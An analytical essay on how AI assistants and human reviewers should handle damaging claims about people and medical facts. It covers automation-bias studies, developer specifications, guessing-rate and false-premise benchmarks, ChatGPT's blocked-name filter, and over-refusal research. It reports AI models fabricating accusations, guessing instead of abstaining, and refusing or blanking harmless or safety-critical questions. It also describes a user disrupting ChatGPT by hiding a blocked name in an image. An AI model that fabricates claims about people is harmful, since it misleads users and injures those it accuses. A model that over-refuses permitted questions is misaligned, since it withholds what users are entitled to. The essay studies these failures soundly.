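Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group got correct suggestions and the other got suggestions with deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

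The newsletter AI-Rx reports a gap of 14 percentage points between the groups' scores, with the other group at 84.9%, and misreads it as the effect of exposure to AI. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better without any.

Experience helps reviewers somewhat when an AI suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then wrong ones for 12 of 40 mammograms, so the figures don't carry over directly to a hospital.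 But they show how strongly a suggestion can affect someone who could get the answer right alone.

### Trust, time pressure and what helps

Reviewers who trust a tool too much may never open the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with reviewers that appear to have been AI models. The drafts were wrong 30% of the time. When the researchers told reviewers the true error rate, every review included at least one lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. When they told reviewers the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it.

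Human reviewers could become less vigilant if a vendor exaggerates its tool's accuracy. Even an honest figure might have this effect as models improve, because people tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare. Managers could counter this by mixing known errors into the queue and measuring how many each reviewer finds, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for harm tiers because some of the most damaging claims, which need the closest review, are also hard to check. The review adds that the AI's explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

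There is less evidence on time pressure. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they were short of time, but matching faces is very different from reading a medical draft. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors working without AI answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. A hurried reviewer is probably also less able to notice a wrong dose, though neither study tested that directly.

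Narrow questions and cited evidence seem to help human reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers judged specific requirements, such as whether the debtor's address was right, with help from the assistant, which cited its sources. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and errors about one of the debt figures fell by 62%. Reviewers also worked 24% to 34% faster.

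Confidence signals might help too. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which physicians see the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial was still recruiting in March 2026. If the signal is based on agreement between repeated answers, mistakes the model makes consistently would get a reassuring colour.

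Careful review can use up much of the time that AI saves. With HAIMEDA, one expert spent half as long writing but twice as long on the final review, and total time fell by 30%. The comparison covered three reports with the system and three without it. Editing an AI draft may even take doctors longer than writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers research based on 146,000 conversations with patients.

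### What a higher tier can buy

Checking claims at a higher tier takes the least work when a computer can search an independent record, as with legal citations, and the most when the claims are accusations against people about whom little is written.

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 AI-written accusations, 50 of them false, and requires a source that matches the person's name and one other detail. An automated check withholds 40 of the false accusations, along with 150 true ones for which it finds no source. That leaves 810 accusations, 10 of them false.

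If reviewers skim each claim for a minute, they need 13.5 hours. If they catch a third of the errors, as the doctors did, about seven of the ten false accusations get through. If they instead spend five minutes on each claim, open the source and miss only one false accusation, they need 67.5 hours. At $60 an hour, the extra 54 hours cost $3,240, or $540 for each of the six additional false accusations stopped, which is small compared with the harm of losing a job or a concert.

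The publisher could also have someone call a court about the 190 withheld accusations, so that it could publish many of the true ones. A search engine that answers within seconds has no time for either kind of human review. On these figures, it would withhold about one in six true accusations, and one in 81 of the accusations it released would still be false.

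## Whether assistants should be more careful on harmful subjects

When an answer has to appear within seconds, no human reviewer can read it first, so a lot depends on how careful the assistant is. Developers can make it more careful on dangerous subjects in several ways, but some of these only add a warning or remove the answer, and do not improve accuracy.

### Six forms of caution

Suppose a parent names a local teacher and asks an assistant whether the teacher has ever been accused of abuse. In one case, two good sources, a newspaper and the teaching regulator, reported that pupils at the school accused the teacher in 2019 and that the regulator then banned the teacher from classrooms. In the other case, nobody has written anything about the teacher.

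| Form of caution | Good sources report a ban | No sources exist |
|---|---|---|
| Looking the claim up | The reply reports the accusation and the ban, with links | The reply reports that a search found nothing |
| Abstaining when unsure | The assistant answers, because its evidence is good enough | The assistant admits that it doesn't know |
| Stating uncertainty | The reply gives the facts and any doubt about whether this is the same person | The reply should admit to having no evidence, but may hint at "possible allegations" |
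| Adding a disclaimer | A true answer comes with a warning that AI makes mistakes | An invented accusation may come with the same warning |
| Asking a question | The parent names the school, and the assistant finds the right person | The parent names the school, but there is still nothing to find |
| Refusing | The parent doesn't learn about the ban | The teacher is safe from an invented accusation |

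A refusal or a standard disclaimer is the same in both cases, so it gives the parent no information about the teacher. Refusing is a reaction to the subject, whereas abstaining depends on the evidence, so an assistant that abstains would answer if it had a better source.

Stating uncertainty works better for a medical dose than for an accusation against someone. A parent told that a dose is uncertain can ask a pharmacist, but once they read that a teacher "may have faced allegations", they have already taken in the allegation, and the teacher has no chance to respond.

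Asking which school the parent means helps the assistant tell apart people with the same name. It is less useful to ask why the parent wants to know, because a neighbour with a grudge can give the same reason as a worried parent, and the assistant can't check it.

A search that finds nothing doesn't clear the teacher either. Suppose the parent has reason to think there is a 20% chance that someone has accused the teacher, and only one accusation in ten ever reaches a public source. An empty search lowers the chance only to about 18%. The law in England and Wales generally bans identifying a teacher accused of a crime by a pupil at their school until the teacher is charged, so many accusations should never appear online. The assistant should therefore state what it searched and avoid implying that the teacher is innocent or guilty.

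### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes its instructions for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

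The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) came close to naming the harms that tiers are meant to prevent. Its examples of "execution errors" were wrong medication dosages and "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that might spread through social media. To reduce the damage, models were supposed to avoid factual mistakes, express uncertainty and give users what they need to make their own decisions. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new version replaces this category with a broader one for failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction between a model that pursues the wrong goal and one that makes a mistake. The distinction is useful here too, because preventing mistaken defamation requires better evidence rather than a change in the model's goals.

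The levels in OpenAI's Model Spec determine who can change an instruction, not how much checking a claim needs. Nobody can override a "root" rule in conversation, but hints in the context can override a "guideline". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that in the February 2025 version, the rule to provide information without giving regulated advice was at the developer level, while the advice to express uncertainty was only a guideline. That guideline called for extra caution where a wrong answer could have serious consequences, which is the idea behind harm tiers. But a user who asked for short, blunt answers might have weakened it without meaning to.

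Letting a hospital's developer change the rule on medical advice is reasonable, since the hospital can add its own checks. It is harder to justify letting a user relax the standard for accusing a third party, because the user can't consent on behalf of the person accused.

Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec puts more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private personal information. This protects the teacher from someone looking for their home address, but it doesn't obviously cover an invented accusation, which exposes no real information. It also shouldn't stop an assistant from reporting a ban the regulator has published. In its highest-level principles, which Mowshowitz says are unchanged, OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in products such as ChatGPT. A published ban on a local teacher seems to qualify.

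Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to be no more and no less confident than the evidence warrants. When a request could cause harm, Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions concern catastrophes such as biological weapons, not defamation. Anthropic also treats needless refusals and excessive warnings as failures with real downsides.

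These considerations resemble the ones in the checking rule, but they mainly help Claude decide whether to assist with a request. They don't specify how sure it must be before stating a damaging fact. Neither company publishes a confidence threshold that rises with the harm, or a list of claims that always need a source.

Judgment can handle cases that no list covers, such as a question that hints at a crime without naming it, but a fixed rule is easier to predict and test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of whether its models follow the Spec, and OpenAI could add the two versions of the teacher question to them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. The teacher question would be a better example because the same words call for different answers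 depending on the evidence.

### How often models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions, to measure how often models guess when they don't know the answer. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

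| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate leaves out every question it answered correctly, so it does not mean that the model gets 59% of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis ranked it second for accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, making 59 errors. Another answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on only 11% of the other 600, making 66 errors. The second model has the lower rate, but 14% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 6% for the first.

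The guessing rate is still useful for harm tiers because it shows what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, as will be the case with most local teachers. A high rate is a reason not to use the model without search for questions about obscure people. But the headline figures are averages across subjects, so they don't show whether a model is more careful about crimes than about film releases.

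Kalai and colleagues complained that most popular tests reward guessing, but AA-Omniscience gives developers a reason to reduce it. It makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Suppose a model can reliably answer half the questions and guesses correctly on a tenth of the others. If it guesses on all the others, its accuracy is 55% and its guessing rate is 100%, so it earns 5.5 points. If it abstains on them, it earns 5 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. The difference of 4.5 points is large, since one point separated the top two models when the firm launched this version of the index in October. However, the test penalizes an invented conviction no more than a wrong date.

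### False premises and facts about people

Users can also put the false claim into the question. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 questions about health, finance and law that each begin with a confidently stated falsehood. In one, the false claim that the police can make anyone identify themselves at any time is followed by a question about who approves search warrants. A model passed if its reply would lead a reader to recognise that the first statement was false. Five of the six models failed that question.

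GPT-5 corrected 90.2% of the falsehoods, and five open models corrected between 69.3% and 78.2%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help write the questions and used a smaller version of it to grade the replies. Human graders agreed with the automated grades on 90% to 95% of a sample.

The test is demanding, since a model could answer the question about search warrants perfectly and still fail for ignoring the falsehood. The same standard would suit accusations. If a parent writes, "As we know, this teacher was accused of abuse, so when did they leave the school?", a reply that gives only the date leaves the accusation unchallenged. Szelestey and colleagues also counted the correct facts in longer answers from one of the models, Qwen3-30B, and found an average of 7.70 with a false premise and 7.65 without one. An answer can therefore leave the falsehood uncorrected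 and otherwise be as accurate as usual.

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The word "unsupported" matters for the teacher because an assistant usually can't prove that nobody ever made an accusation, but it can point out that it has found no evidence of one.

OpenAI's PersonQA test, unlike AdversaRiskQA, has questions about named people. Its April 2025 results show that a more capable model can make more errors. The o3 model answered 59% of the questions correctly and fabricated answers to 33%, while its predecessor, o1, answered 47% correctly and fabricated answers to 16%. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both measures, with 36% correct and 48% fabricated. OpenAI has since retired o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT, so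 these figures don't describe current assistants. The newer experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which models confused similar scientists, suggests that the problem persists.

Both tests use people with a public record, and neither concentrates on accusations. A more relevant test would ask about invented teachers with plausible names and towns. Any accusation in the replies would be fabricated, and the test would hurt nobody as long as the names didn't belong to real teachers. Researchers could also ask about real teachers whom a regulator has banned, to see whether the assistant withholds true information. Without these questions, a model could pass by always refusing.

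### The disappearing disclaimer

Medical disclaimers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the replies for phrases warning that the AI was not a doctor. The share of replies with such a warning fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

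The study counted phrases and didn't measure harm to patients. The lost warnings may have done little good, because the standard warning made no difference in the earlier trial with medical students. Users also find such warnings annoying. OpenAI advertised in its release notes that a March 2026 update to ChatGPT would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

Removing a caveat helps only if the caveat was unnecessary. A model can drop "I am not a doctor" with little loss, but it has to keep "Go to hospital tonight if the swelling spreads" because that warning changes what the patient does. Training a model to sound less cautious could remove both kinds of caveat, so developers should test separately whether the model still gives essential warnings. Even a good disclaimer does little for the teacher, although it may help the developer in court.

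### ChatGPT's forbidden names

OpenAI has also used a much cruder form of caution by blocking some people's names altogether. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other blocked names, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who had threatened to sue, and Jonathan Turley, the law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of harassment. Also blocked were the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the American journalist David Faber and Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data-protection authority who said he had asked OpenAI to remove his data.

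OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again. The company didn't give a public reason for each of the other names. The sudden error messages suggest that separate software was cutting off the replies, since a model that declines a question normally writes a sentence explaining why.

A filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing "Brian Hood" reliably stopped it from writing "Brian Hood took bribes". ChatGPT could still make the same claim about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire", Hood's office at the time. The filter also blocked the true statement that Brian Hood had helped to expose the bribery.

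Blocking a name also affected people who shared it but had nothing to do with the dispute. A teacher could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a David Faber, and a recruiter could not have used it to summarise the CV of an applicant with that name. If 200 people have the same name, a filter that protects one of them obstructs the other 199. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already faced years of trouble because a wanted Chechen militant had used his name as an alias.

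The filter also gave strangers a way to disrupt ChatGPT. Ars Technica reported that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside interrupted a session with an image containing "David Mayer" in barely legible text. In principle, a website could have hidden a blocked name on a page to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

A name filter assigns people to a harm tier by whether they have complained. It gives Hood the strongest possible protection but none to the teacher, who doesn't know what ChatGPT has written and so can't complain. After a serious complaint, a temporary name filter may be better than repeating the accusation, but filtering only the false claim would do less damage to other people with the same name.

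### The case for more caution

The assistant is often the only thing that can stop a false claim before somebody reads it. If the claim is about a teacher, a court can compensate the teacher later, but only if the teacher finds out. A careful parent who reads the claim can check it, but another may move their child to a different class and tell two friends why. None of them has any reason to contact the teacher, who may never learn of the claim.

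Extra caution also does the user less harm here than with medical advice, where withholding an answer can be the more dangerous mistake. A parent whose question about a teacher goes unanswered can still contact the school or look at the regulator's published decisions. If a child is in immediate danger, the parent should contact the police or child protection services whatever the teacher's record is, and the assistant can give that advice without accusing anyone.

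This supports requiring high confidence for accusations, but not banning the subject or applying the same threshold to every question about health or law. "Harmful subject" is therefore too broad a category. A claim that a named doctor abused a patient is on the same subject as an explanation of how to recognise abuse, but only the claim needs a source about the doctor.

### The case against refusing

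A refusal protects the banned teacher as well as the innocent one. Parents have a strong interest in knowing about a ban, and the regulator published the decision so that people could find it. If assistants replace search engines for many users, a record that no assistant will mention becomes much harder to find. People with something to hide would also have a reason to demand that developers block their names.

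Models that refuse more dangerous requests have tended to refuse more harmless ones too. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 safe questions that look unsafe, such as how to "kill" a computer program. A Llama 2 model running with Meta's standard instructions fully refused 38% of them. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) ranked 32 models by how often they refused toxic requests and by how often they refused harmless ones, and found a correlation of about 0.9 between the two rankings. These models are too old for their refusal rates to describe current assistants, but the trade-off is likely to persist in any model that reacts to how a question looks.

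AdversaRiskQA provides newer evidence, though it wasn't designed to measure refusals. Some models returned blank or useless replies, which initially counted as failures. When Szelestey and colleagues removed the affected questions, the score of Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the open models, rose from 73.3% to 94.7%, while GPT-5's rose only from 90.2% to 91.4%. In law, many of these failures involved police powers, criminal liability or people's rights in detention. In health, they often involved pregnancy, mental health or treatment. Finance questions had fewer of them.

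The researchers suspect that safety filters caused the failures, though they didn't confirm this, and some failures were plainly formatting faults. The remaining questions may also have been easier. But if the researchers are right, the models gave blank replies to some of the questions where a false belief was most dangerous. Someone who wrongly believes they have no right to a lawyer needs a correction, which a blank reply doesn't provide.

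Refusing also works only if the model recognises the harm tier. An innocent question can produce an accusation, as happened with the MacIsaac summary, and a rule triggered by the question would miss it. The same rule might block a question about a teacher who campaigns against abuse. Screening the draft answer instead avoids both problems.

OpenAI moved away from outright refusals in September 2025, when it changed the Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", which means giving as much help as the model safely can. On the teacher question, the assistant could explain how to search the regulator's decisions and whom to contact with a concern. This would help the parent in both cases without accusing anyone. But if the assistant has already found the ban, it would be strange to send the parent to look for it.

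### Does looking it up escape the dilemma?

Searching first seems to give the parent the truth about a teacher and protect an innocent one. How well it works depends on how often the search wrongly links the teacher to someone else's record. Suppose parents ask about 1,000 teachers, 20 of whom have a documented accusation. The figures in the table are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely.

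| What the assistant does | Documented accusations reported | False accusations made |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 8 | 10 |
| Refuses every question | 0 | 0 |
| Searches and matches the name | 18 | 15 |
| Searches and also matches the school or age | 16 | 1 |

Searching by name alone finds most of the real accusations, but it produces more false ones than answering from memory, because people with common names are confused with others who committed crimes. The false accusations come with links to genuine articles, so parents are more likely to believe them. Requiring a second detail besides the name loses two real accusations and removes 14 of the 15 false ones.

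That is a large improvement, but 16 right out of 17 is only 94%. If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a true report is useful, the threshold is 99% and the assistant should still say nothing. To reach 99% while reporting 16 real accusations, it could wrongly accuse no more than about one in 6,000 of the teachers without a record, because there are 49 of them for every teacher with one. If parents asked mostly about teachers who had been in the news, and 200 of the 1,000 had a record, wrongly accusing one in 500 of the others would be good enough.

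Assistants could get closer to this standard with better sources. OpenAI now offers developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical index and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A similar tool for checking accusations could search regulators' decisions, which usually give the person's full name, age and workplace. It would work well for teachers and doctors but poorly for plumbers, who often have no regulator.

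A medical index is also easier to use safely. A page about a drug applies to everyone who takes it, although the right dose may differ, while a page about a convicted teacher applies only to that teacher. If the assistant can't tell whether the page is about the right teacher, it can still direct the parent to the regulator's search page without repeating the accusation. The parent, who knows the teacher's age and where they used to work, may be able to rule out a namesake in a few minutes.
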